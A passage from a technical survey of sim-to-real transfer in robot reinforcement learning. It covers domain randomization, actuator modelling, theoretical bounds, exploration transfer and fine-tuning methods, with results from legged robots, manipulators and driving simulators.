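4. Domain randomization gives each copy slightly different physics. Tan and colleagues varied the mass by up to 20% either way, the floor's friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25 and the sensor delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds. They also pushed the simulated robot every 1.2 seconds.
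5. The finished policy runs on the real robot. It reads the robot's tilt, rotation and usually its joint angles, and outputs a target angle for each joint, often about 50 times a second. A simpler controller then converts each target to a torque, up to 1,000 times a second.

That controller works like a spring with a damper:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed.

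Simulation makes it practical to train a policy for many steps. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, used up to 240 million steps per policy, which would take a single robot about 70 days without a break. Their 1,600 simulated robots finished in six to eight hours. Most projects still use real data, but to improve the simulator rather than to train the policy directly.

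### Motor errors on the Minitaur and ANYmal

Tan and colleagues first used a standard simulator in which motor commands took effect immediately and sensor readings arrived without delay. On the real Minitaur, the effect of a command took 15 to 19 milliseconds to reach the policy's computer, and the torque levelled off as the current rose. A policy trained in the standard simulator learned to walk slowly, but the real robot fell immediately when running it. After they added the delay and a better motor model to the simulator, the policy learned to gallop, reaching 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

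They then tested which changes mattered for trotting. They trained 100 policies each in the standard simulator, the standard simulator with random pushes, and the improved simulator with random pushes. They ran each group's three policies with the highest simulated returns on the robot, three times each. All of these policies did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did comparably well on the robot. Random pushes therefore could not make up for the missing motor physics. Leaving out either the delay or the motor model was enough to cause failure.

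The improved policies were about as fast as gaits that experts had tuned by hand, and used 35% less power when galloping and 23% less when trotting.

Hwangbo and colleagues faced a harder modelling problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each of its 12 motors drives its joint through a spring, and the control software adds delays. The researchers recorded the joints for less than four minutes while the feet made and broke contact with the ground. They trained a network to predict each joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, at the current moment and two earlier ones. On recordings not used in training, the network's typical error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumes a perfect motor.

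They also trained policies with the perfect-motor model and with a detailed formula that they had adjusted for more than a week. On the real robot, both policies made the legs shake violently, and neither could take a step without falling. The policy trained with the learned network followed random speed commands with an average error of 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best existing hand-designed controller. A policy trained for speed reached 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, compared with 1.58 in simulation.

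The rest of the simulator was only roughly right. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to 20% in the robot's mass and inertia, so they trained each policy on 30 versions of the body. Over more than three months, the policies kept working even after the researchers added about two kilograms of equipment and replaced one drive with another whose spring was three times stiffer. Yet an error in the simulated motors' response during training had made walking impossible. Perhaps the policies could tolerate an altered spring but not a delay that was absent from training.

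### Is randomization necessary?

Both teams randomized the physics, so their results don't show whether a policy can transfer without randomization. Xie and colleagues tested this on the Laikago, a four-legged robot. Another team had been unable to transfer policies to it without further adaptation on the hardware. Xie and colleagues trained policies to trot and to pace, a gait in which both legs on one side swing together, without randomizing the dynamics. The policies worked on the real robot.

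They suspected that the earlier team had difficulties because the policy had no estimate of the body's velocity and the joint controllers were very stiff. They tried each of these design choices on its own, with and without randomization. The table shows the largest sensor delay and sideways push that each kind of policy survived in simulation, averaged over three policies, and the outcome on the robot.

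| Policy | Delay survived (ms) | Push survived (newtons) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 17 | 43 | Works |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 12 | 22 | Fails |
| Pace, no velocity estimate, randomized | 38 | 13 | Fails |
| Trot, original design | 17 | 50 | Works |
| Trot, stiff joints | 17 | 18 | Fails |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 41 | 12 | Fails |

Randomization more than doubled the delay that the altered policies could tolerate, but it made them worse at resisting pushes, and they still failed on the robot. The extra tolerance did not help because the Laikago's real delay is under four milliseconds. When Xie and colleagues randomized the original trotting policy, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot.

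Tan and colleagues found that randomization helped on the Minitaur. The two findings are compatible, since the Minitaur's delay was several times longer than the Laikago's and it varied, so a policy trained with one fixed delay would often run under a different one. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of longer delays by adding artificial delay to the Laikago. Without randomization, policies failed above 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with only the delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, still worked at 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. They recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause problems in simulated tests. But they ran only one policy for each gait in the hardware robustness tests, and they expected running and jumping to be harder to transfer.

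### The price of covering many possibilities

Randomization can make a policy cautious. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the robot's motors are strong or weak. A bold gait earns a reward of 10 with strong motors but 2 with weak ones, because the robot falls. A cautious gait earns 7 with either. A policy trained only with strong motors learns the bold gait, while one trained equally often with both learns the cautious gait, which averages 7 instead of 6. Randomization lowers the reward by 3 if the real motors are strong and raises it by 5 if they are weak.

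A policy with memory can do better by walking cautiously for the first tenth of the episode, working out from the robot's response how strong the motors are, and switching to the bold gait if they are strong. It then earns 9.7 with strong motors and 7 with weak ones.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a general version of this. They measure how much return a randomized policy loses in the real environment compared with the best possible policy there. The loss could be as large as the number of steps in an episode, H. If training randomizes over M simulated environments, the loss is at most a constant times

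D × √(M³ × H × log(MH)),

where D limits how long the robot needs to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If every pair of environments differs clearly in at least one state and action, the total loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of H.

The result depends on four conditions:

- The real environment is one of the M simulated ones, and training draws each of them equally often.
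- Training finds the policy with the best average return over all of them.
- The policy can use everything it has observed so far in the episode.
- In each environment, the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it chooses its actions well.

Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M environments. The randomized policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses add up to at most MC. Each loss is measured against the best policy for that environment, so none can be negative, and the loss in the real environment is therefore at most MC. The harder part of the proof is constructing a policy with a small C, which Chen and colleagues do with a learner that explores efficiently.

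They also prove that for some sets of environments, any policy must lose on the order of √(DMH), so growth with the square root of H is unavoidable in general. When a parameter such as friction can take any value in a range, training must have a reasonable chance of drawing an environment close to the real one, and the policy must perform similarly in nearby environments. Without such a condition, the loss can again grow in proportion to H.

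The bound is too loose to predict how well a particular robot will perform. With four environments and D = 10, and ignoring the constant, it falls below the largest possible loss only when an episode lasts more than about 81,000 steps, or 27 minutes at 50 decisions a second. The theorem also doesn't cover the policies on the Minitaur and the Laikago, because they had no memory. The condition on D fails for a robot that breaks when it falls, or that can't get up afterward. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate policy for getting up, which righted ANYmal from all nine poses they tried.

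The first condition is the hardest to check, since the engineer can only randomize what the simulator includes. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) points out that varying masses and inertias can't reproduce joint flexibility, so it adds state-dependent disturbances to the simulated joint torques instead. In its simulated tests, a policy trained with conventional randomization succeeded 94.1% of the time within its training ranges and 89.5% outside them.

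Engineers often learn what to randomize from trials on the real robot. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, walked with overly stiff ankles in its first hardware trials, so the researchers added random bumps to the simulated ground. They started training on flat ground because the randomization might have spoiled the style of the movements. Real trials can therefore influence a policy trained only in simulation, because people use the results to adjust the simulator.

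### Faster and more forceful movements

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a G1 to copy athletic movements from videos of people. The policies trained in simulation could perform the movements on the real robot, but not accurately. The researchers recorded the real robot with motion-capture cameras and replayed its commands in the simulator, where the simulated robot drifted from the recording. They then trained a second network to adjust the commands so that the simulated robot matched the real one. If the simulated motors were too strong, for example, this network would weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot, like the real one, failed to jump. They continued training the original policy in the corrected simulator and ran it on the real robot without the second network.

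The table shows the average error in the position of the robot's body parts for two movements, a kick and a one-legged basketball celebration. The correction was not trained on the celebration.

| Movement | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm | 18% |
| Celebration | 159 mm | 112 mm | 30% |

The original policies had trained with randomization, so randomization had not closed this gap. The evidence is limited to two movements, which Gao and colleagues chose because the simulator reproduced them with visible errors. Two robots broke during data collection, and correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, so the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings.

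Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, needed only 6.5 minutes of walking data from a G1 and no motion-capture cameras. Their network also adjusts the simulated motor commands. Their simulator lets a foot sink slightly into the floor and computes the force from the depth, so raising the simulated robot by two millimetres roughly halves the force. If a replay starts at the wrong height, the network learns to compensate for the height error instead of the motors' behaviour. The researchers therefore trained another network to estimate, from the robot's joint and motion sensors, the foot position that would give the right force.

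They compared policies trained in the simulator with and without the correction:

- In running tests at commanded speeds of up to 2.5 metres per second, both policies reached similar speeds, but the corrected one used 20% less torque. At 3 metres per second, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds, and the corrected one kept going.
- When the robot had to pull down on a band with a set force, the correction reduced the average error by 43%.
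- Both policies could copy a recorded jump. After further training to jump higher, the uncorrected policy failed on landing and the corrected one landed stably.

The jump result is consistent with the earlier warning that training exploits simulator errors. A policy that copies a recorded jump has little opportunity to exploit them, but a reward for height encourages a policy to use any strength the simulated motors have beyond that of the real ones. The 20% saving is harder to interpret because only the uncorrected policies were trained with randomized robot properties, and that randomization may have caused some of the wasted torque.

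Bjelonic and colleagues also trained without randomizing the robot's dynamics. They hung each robot in the air, swung its legs for 20 to 60 seconds, and fitted about 49 parameters for friction, inertia, sensor offsets and delay. Their ANYmal used 32% less energy per metre than with earlier policies. They had also rewritten the reward to penalise energy losses, so the saving cannot be attributed to the better simulator alone.

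At top speed, the limits of the motors matter most. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's, so the faster it turns, the less torque it can deliver. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, built a detailed model of this effect for BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot. In a second simulator, policies trained with the full model reached 12.4 metres per second, compared with 11.7 for a simplified motor model and 11.0 for constant torque limits. The three were compared only in simulation, but the policy trained with the full model also ran outdoors. The next table compares its speed with others that Tao and colleagues collected from published work, and with those of the Minitaur and ANYmal.

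| Robot or method | Simulated speed (m/s) | Real speed (m/s) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, galloping | 1.34 | 1.18 | −12% |
| Minitaur, trotting | 0.50 | 0.60 | +20% |
| ANYmal | 1.58 | 1.5 | −5% |
| RLvRL | 5.7 | 3.9 | −32% |
| HACL | 6.7 | 4.1 | −39% |
| Hound | 6.5 | 5.9 | −9% |
| BlackPanther2 | 12.4 | 11.65 | −6% |

The fastest robot has one of the smallest differences between simulated and real performance, so speed alone doesn't determine the size of the difference. Tao and colleagues credit accurate motor limits, which is plausible, but these projects also differ in hardware, ground and training. On a treadmill, BlackPanther2 reached 13.2 metres per second, faster than in simulation.

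### Why balance tolerates errors

Frequent feedback keeps small errors from building up. Suppose a simulator error pushes the robot's body one millimetre off course at every step. Without feedback, the body is half a metre off after 500 steps, or ten seconds. If the policy removes a tenth of the current deviation at each step, the deviation levels off at ten millimetres. In the simulation lemma's worst case, by contrast, the robot falls and never recovers.

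Hardware tests suggest that feedback matters. The Laikago fell sideways when its policy had no velocity estimate, and the Minitaur's policies failed when the simulator left out the sensor delay. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the pushing robot also uses new camera images to correct its course, though less often.

Soft joints may help with errors in contact. If a foot lands early and stops its joint 0.1 radians short of the target angle, the Laikago's usual stiffness of 40 produces a torque of 4 newton metres, and the leg gives a little. The stiffer setting of 160 produces 16 newton metres. On the real robot, the stiff policy sometimes kicked a foot backwards at a point in the gait when the foot was supposed to be on the ground. Xie and colleagues suggest that soft joints let the policy control force instead of position. Their recordings of the joint angles fit this explanation,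 but they did not test it separately, and they saw the stiff policy fail on only one robot with one gait.

Gravity also limits the error in the simulated contact forces. In steady walking, the upward force from the ground must average the robot's weight. If the simulated floor is too soft, the body settles a little lower until the force matches its weight. Nothing similar limits the error in how a pushed block slides. This argument is physically sound, but none of these studies measured how much this limit contributes to walking's tolerance of simulator error.

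Walking also has a looser standard of success than pushing. Xie and colleagues counted a robustness test as passed if the robot stayed balanced for ten seconds, even if it ignored the commanded speed, and a foot that lands two centimetres from its intended spot usually does no harm. In the simulated pushing task, the block had to end within 1.5 centimetres of its goal. Legged robots also become sensitive to simulator errors when they have to meet a stricter standard, as the G1 did when it had to pull with a set force or land a high jump. The G1's tolerance of these errors therefore depended as much on the task as on its having legs.

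Finally, unlike most manipulation policies, most of these walking policies use no cameras, so the difference between real and simulated images can't affect them. In *AffordSim* (2026), for example, manipulation policies trained only in simulation put a banana on a plate in at most five of ten real trials, and changes to the simulated background affected the result. Comparing such a policy with a walking policy therefore mixes errors in physics with errors in appearance. None of these studies tested both a walking robot and a manipulating robot with the same error in contact forces and accurate readings of their surroundings, so how much of the difference between them comes from contact remains untested.

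## Using a wrong simulator to guide exploration or as a starting model

Simulator errors do more harm in hammering, pushing and inserting parts than in walking, and the simulator's best policy may never succeed on the real robot. The simulator can still help, because even if it models a puck's sliding incorrectly, it may place the puck correctly and show roughly how to reach it. Engineers can use it to choose what to try in the target environment, to judge which situations are promising, or to get an initial policy or dynamics model, which they then correct with target data.

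### Exploring a corridor

Suppose a robot needs 20 moves to get through a corridor. At every step it can move forward or leave by a side exit, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. The 20th move is through a heavy door. It gives a reward of 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. The door opens 25% of the time in the simulator and 75% of the time in the target environment, and the two are otherwise identical.

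In the simulator, the best policy leaves at once, because leaving earns 0.5 and walking to the door earns 0.25 on average. In the target, the best policy walks to the door and earns 0.75 on average. Suppose the engineer starts from the simulator's policy and lets it take a random action 10% of the time while it learns in the target. The policy then moves forward only 5% of the time and reaches the door in an episode with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. A learner that starts from scratch and acts at random reaches the door about once in 524,000 episodes.

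The engineer could instead use the simulator to train a policy that reaches every part of the corridor. This policy also walks to the door every time in the target, because the simulator and the target are identical until the last move. If it tries the door 20 times, there is about a 99% chance that the door opens on more than half of the attempts, so the learner almost always discovers that walking to the door is better than leaving.

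The corridor simplifies an example from Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They distinguish direct transfer, which takes the policy that solves the task in the simulator, from exploration transfer, which takes a set of policies that together visit as much of the simulator as possible. They argue for exploration transfer because solving a task often needs precise actions, while collecting useful data about it doesn't.

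### The theorem

Wagenmaker and colleagues consider episodes of H steps with A possible actions. The simulator and the target differ only in their dynamics, by a total variation distance of at most e for every state and action. The number of states may be huge, but d numbers summarise each state and action, and the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of those numbers. The learner can fit functions to data by least squares and take random actions, as most practical learners do.

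Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each step h of the episode, it trains policies in the simulator that together vary all d numbers at that step.
2. In the target, it repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, runs it up to step h, and takes random actions for the rest of the episode.
3. It estimates the value of each action from the target data, starting with the last step and working backwards.
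4. It runs the resulting policy and the simulator's best policy in the target and keeps the one that earns more.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, a number of target episodes proportional to d²H¹⁶/ε⁸, up to a logarithmic factor, suffices to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible in the target environment. This number is polynomial in the episode length H. In corridor-like problems, the alternatives are exponential in H: direct transfer with random actions needs on the order of 2^H episodes, and random exploration without a simulator needs about 2^(H/2).

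The simulator must satisfy

e ≤ λ / (64·d·H·A³),

where λ measures how easily policies in the simulator can vary all d numbers. The limit doesn't depend on ε, so one simulator with a fixed error is enough for any required accuracy.

However, the limit on e is very strict. For the corridor-like problem in the proof, e must be at most 1/(8,192·H), or about 0.000006 with 20 steps. By the simulation lemma, in the form Wagenmaker and colleagues use, the best policy in such a simulator loses at most 2H²e, or 0.005, in the target. So the theorem covers cases in which direct transfer already comes close to the best return and the engineer wants the small remainder. Exploration transfer also works in the door example, where e = 0.5 is far above the limit. The theorem therefore gives a sufficient condition, and Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether a looser one would do.

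The powers are also too large for the formula to predict how many episodes a robot needs. For 20-step episodes, H¹⁶ is about 7 × 10²⁰, while 2^H is only about a million. Even ignoring d and ε, H¹⁶ is smaller than 2^H only for episodes longer than about 110 steps.

The saving is also measured against learners that explore at random. A learner that seeks out places it has rarely visited could reach the door in a few dozen episodes without a simulator, although such methods are hard to run with large neural networks. The theorem is therefore consistent with the worst cases of Jiang and of Qu and colleagues, in which a simulator doesn't help even the best possible learner.

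### What the simulator's policies can miss

Exploration transfer fails if a policy can explore the simulator fully without visiting what matters in the target. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove this with an example equivalent to choosing among four buttons. In the simulator, button 1 never gives a reward, and buttons 2, 3 and 4 each give one half the time. Because those three buttons behave identically, pressing only 1 and 4 covers every distinct behavior in the simulator. If button 2 gives a reward slightly more often in the target, a policy that presses only 1 and 4 will never discover this.

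The random actions in the algorithm's second step prevent this. When e is small enough, the exploration policies come within a logarithmic number of steps of every state that matters, and random actions can cover that distance without an exponential number of attempts. If the simulator is less accurate, this is not guaranteed, and an opening that exists only in the target may be too far from any state the policies visit.

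### A puck on a real table

Wagenmaker and colleagues train a group of robot exploration policies together with a classifier that predicts, from the state, which policy is acting. Each policy receives the task reward plus a bonus for being easy to recognise, so the policies visit different states while staying relevant to the task. In a simulated test, a bonus for variety without the task reward worked much worse.

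Their real task was to push a puck 75 millimetres wide from the centre of a table to its edge. The policy received the positions of the hand and the puck and moved the hand eight times a second. A policy trained in simulation failed on the real robot, even though its training had varied the friction of the table. The researchers then compared two ways of collecting real data. Direct transfer used the simulator's best policy as it learned, and exploration transfer used 15 exploration policies. Each run had about 90 minutes of real-world training. The robot learned the task in all six runs with exploration transfer and in none of the six with direct transfer. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. Training from scratch on the real robot did worse than either method.

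Both learners used the same settings and initially trained on simulator data, which they phased out over 3,000 steps, so the difference comes mainly from how they collected real data. According to the researchers, the exploration policies pushed the puck more successfully, which gave the learner much more data on how the puck moves.

Exploration policies can also waste target data. In a simulated test, an arm holding chopsticks had to touch a hanging ball and received a reward only when it did. The simulator's best policy never touched the ball in the target. The exploration policies sometimes did, but most earned no reward in the simulator, so the researchers first had to run them in the target to find the useful ones. On a fragile robot, this search could be expensive.

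### Values learned in simulation

Instead of a policy, the engineer can keep the value network from the simulator. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replace the reward r with

r + g·V(next state) − V(current state),

where V is the value learned in simulation and g is the discount factor. Suppose a hand moves from a state with value 6 to one with value 7, and the task gives no reward until the end. With g = 0.99, the new reward is 0.93. If the hand stays where it is, the reward is −0.06. The learner therefore finds out at every step whether it is making progress.

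The method also shortens the horizon, the number of steps over which the learner adds up rewards. Over H steps, the simulated values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the real reward over those steps, plus g^H times the simulated value of the last state, minus the simulated value of the starting state, which the learner can't change. The learner uses real data to learn how to reach a good state H steps away, and the simulator to decide which states are good. With a horizon of one step, it tries to increase the simulated value. As the horizon grows, the simulator has less influence and helps less.

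Yin and colleagues call the simulated values "improvable" if, in every state, some action in the target makes the reward plus the discounted value of the next state at least as large as the value of the current state. A policy that always takes such an action earns at least the simulated value, because the rewards make up for any drop in value along the way. If the simulated values are within v of the best target values, the policy loses at most v. For a horizon of four steps and a discount factor of 0.99, an earlier bound that doesn't use this condition allows a loss of about 24 times v, ignoring constants.

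The condition can hold even when the dynamics gap is large. Yin and colleagues give the example of a pendulum with friction that the simulator ignores. If the motor is strong enough to cancel the friction, the real pendulum can make every movement the simulated one can, using different torques. The simulator's values depend on the movements, so they still apply to the real pendulum.

This method would fail in the corridor. Every position there has a simulated value of 0.5, because the robot can always leave. With a horizon of one step and any discounting, moving forward looks slightly worse than leaving, so the robot leaves and never tries the door. Its loss is about 0.25, the error in the simulated value. A horizon of 20 steps would include the door's real reward, but the learner would have to find the door without help from the simulated values.

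Yin and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that hammered a nail, inserted a table leg into a hole, and pushed a puck, a towel and a squashy ball. The simulator treated the towel and the ball as pucks. Policies trained only in simulation did poorly on all five tasks, even with domain randomization or a simulator adjusted to real data. With values learned in simulation as a guide, the arm reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour of real training, and 70% at insertion within two hours. Ordinary fine-tuning was slower and reached lower success rates. Changing the reward without shortening the horizon also did worse. The researchers didn't use simulator transitions during real training because they had found that these didn't help.

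The best horizon depends on the task. In simulated tests, changing the horizon hardly affected a walking robot but mattered a lot when a robot had to put a peg in a hole, where longer horizons worked better. Tasks that need precise movements are more sensitive to errors in the simulated values, and the engineer may have to collect more target data to find the right horizon.

### Starting from the simulator's policy

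Ordinary fine-tuning starts with both the policy and the value network trained in the simulator, and it can destroy a policy that worked moderately well. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100 training runs on three real robots to trace the problem to the value network, which overestimates some actions because they worked under the simulator's physics. The policy shifts towards those actions, which lead the robot into states where the estimates are even less reliable.

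They correct the value network before its errors can degrade the policy. To do this, they update the policy in smaller steps, and only once for every 20 updates of the value network. If each update shrinks the value error by 10%, then one update leaves 90% of it and 20 updates leave about 12%. All three robots improved with this schedule, while none did with the usual one-to-one schedule. An arm that had often failed to grasp a cube succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training. As and colleagues also recommend keeping old data in the training batches at first and then reducing its share to zero, so that the simulator's errors don't limit the final policy.

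*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) shows how much a starting policy can save. The learner controlled a self-driving car's surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements, to find situations in which the car hits the pedestrian at a crossing. Its reward favoured likely collisions. The target was an accurate simulator, and the less accurate simulator rounded every variable to one decimal place. The learner first found a collision in the less accurate simulator. It then practised in the accurate one, starting near the end of the recorded collision and moving the starting point earlier each time it caused another collision.

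| Method | Accurate steps to find a failure | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search in the accurate simulator only | 46,800 | 0 |
| Start from the cheap collision, with a new policy | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| Start from the cheap collision, with the cheap simulator's policy | 2,840 | 57,200 |

The last two rows both use the inaccurate simulator, so the drop from 13,320 to 2,840 reflects only the benefit of adding the policy to the recorded collision. The fastest method takes more steps in total than the direct search, so it saves computing time only if a step in the inaccurate simulator takes less than about three quarters as long as a step in the accurate one. Koren and colleagues report a single figure for each method, so the variation between runs is unknown.

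In another test, the accurate simulator had a completely different model of the car's sensors. The gap between the two simulators was far larger, and the policy from the less accurate one didn't fit the accurate one at all. Starting from the collision found in the less accurate simulator, with a new policy, still cut the search from 135,000 steps in the accurate simulator to 6,330, the largest relative reduction among the tests of this method.

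In several cases, Koren and colleagues found that the policy trained in the inaccurate simulator never led to a failure, although a new policy did. They suspect that the pretrained policy had settled on a narrow set of actions and stopped exploring. They recommend trying it first and starting again with a new policy if it finds no failure. Both methods also favour collisions like the one in the inaccurate simulator, and may miss dangers that exist only in the accurate one. This matters little to an engineer who wants an example of a failure, but it could lead to a serious underestimate of how often the car fails.

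### The simulator as a first model of the dynamics

A learner can also build its own model of the target's dynamics and use the simulator as a first guess. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIMPEL, a method that starts with a prior, a description of which dynamics are plausible before the learner has seen any target data. The prior combines the simulator, run with many randomly chosen values of unknown quantities such as mass and length, with a random smooth function that stands for everything the simulator leaves out. The engineer chooses the function's typical size and how quickly it changes from one state to another. SIMPEL then trains a group of neural networks to fit the target data while staying close to the prior where there are no data. The disagreement between the networks shows how uncertain the model is.

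The error term determines how quickly the learner stops relying on the simulator. Suppose the learner estimates a single number from n target measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and the engineer expects the simulator to be off by about k. The weight on the simulator follows the formula from the speed example, with k in place of the bias and unlimited simulator episodes. With k = 0.3, the weight is 53% after 10 measurements, 10% after 100 and 0.1% after 10,000. If the engineer sets k to 0.03 but the simulator is actually off by 0.3, the weight after 100 measurements is still 92%, and the squared error is more than seven times that of target-only estimation. The method is therefore safe only if the engineer doesn't set k too low.

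Treven and colleagues tested SIMPEL on a pendulum, gene activity in single cells, a greenhouse and a racing car, using a simple simulator of each as the prior and a more complete one as the target. SIMPEL predicted the target best when there were few data, and about as well as the best alternative when there were many. A version without the error term did as well as SIMPEL on three of the systems, but it predicted the pendulum less accurately when there were many data, presumably because no choice of mass or length can reproduce friction or air resistance.

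They also taught a real radio-controlled car to park in reverse by drifting. The simulator was a simple bicycle model, which doesn't describe drifting. The car learned in about half as many episodes as it did when the same method had no simulator. By the tenth episode, after roughly half a minute of driving, it parked almost perfectly, while the car trained without a simulator drove away from the target. Here the simulator also guided exploration, because a policy trained on a roughly right model takes the car to the area where the learner needs data.

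In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) train networks in simulation to predict dynamics, rewards and values, then update only the dynamics network on the real robot, which plans its movements by comparing predicted outcomes. On a Teflon-covered slope, the original network predicted that a robot dog's feet would grip, but after fine-tuning it correctly predicted that they would slip. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data on each of four tasks, the method typically scored about twice as high as any alternative. Updating the value network as well made the robot forget what it had learned in simulation, but keeping that network fixed can limit final performance if it can't distinguish a good real attempt from a very good one.

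The dynamics network also needs data from more than successful attempts. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots, collects real data with the simulator's policy, several earlier versions of it and slightly randomised copies, while keeping every policy controllable so that the robot stays safe. Levy and colleagues measured the effect of variety in the simulator data on a simulated peg insertion task. The robot succeeded 90% of the time when they trained on a mixture of expert attempts, mistakes and recoveries, compared with 10% when they trained on the same amount of data from the expert alone.
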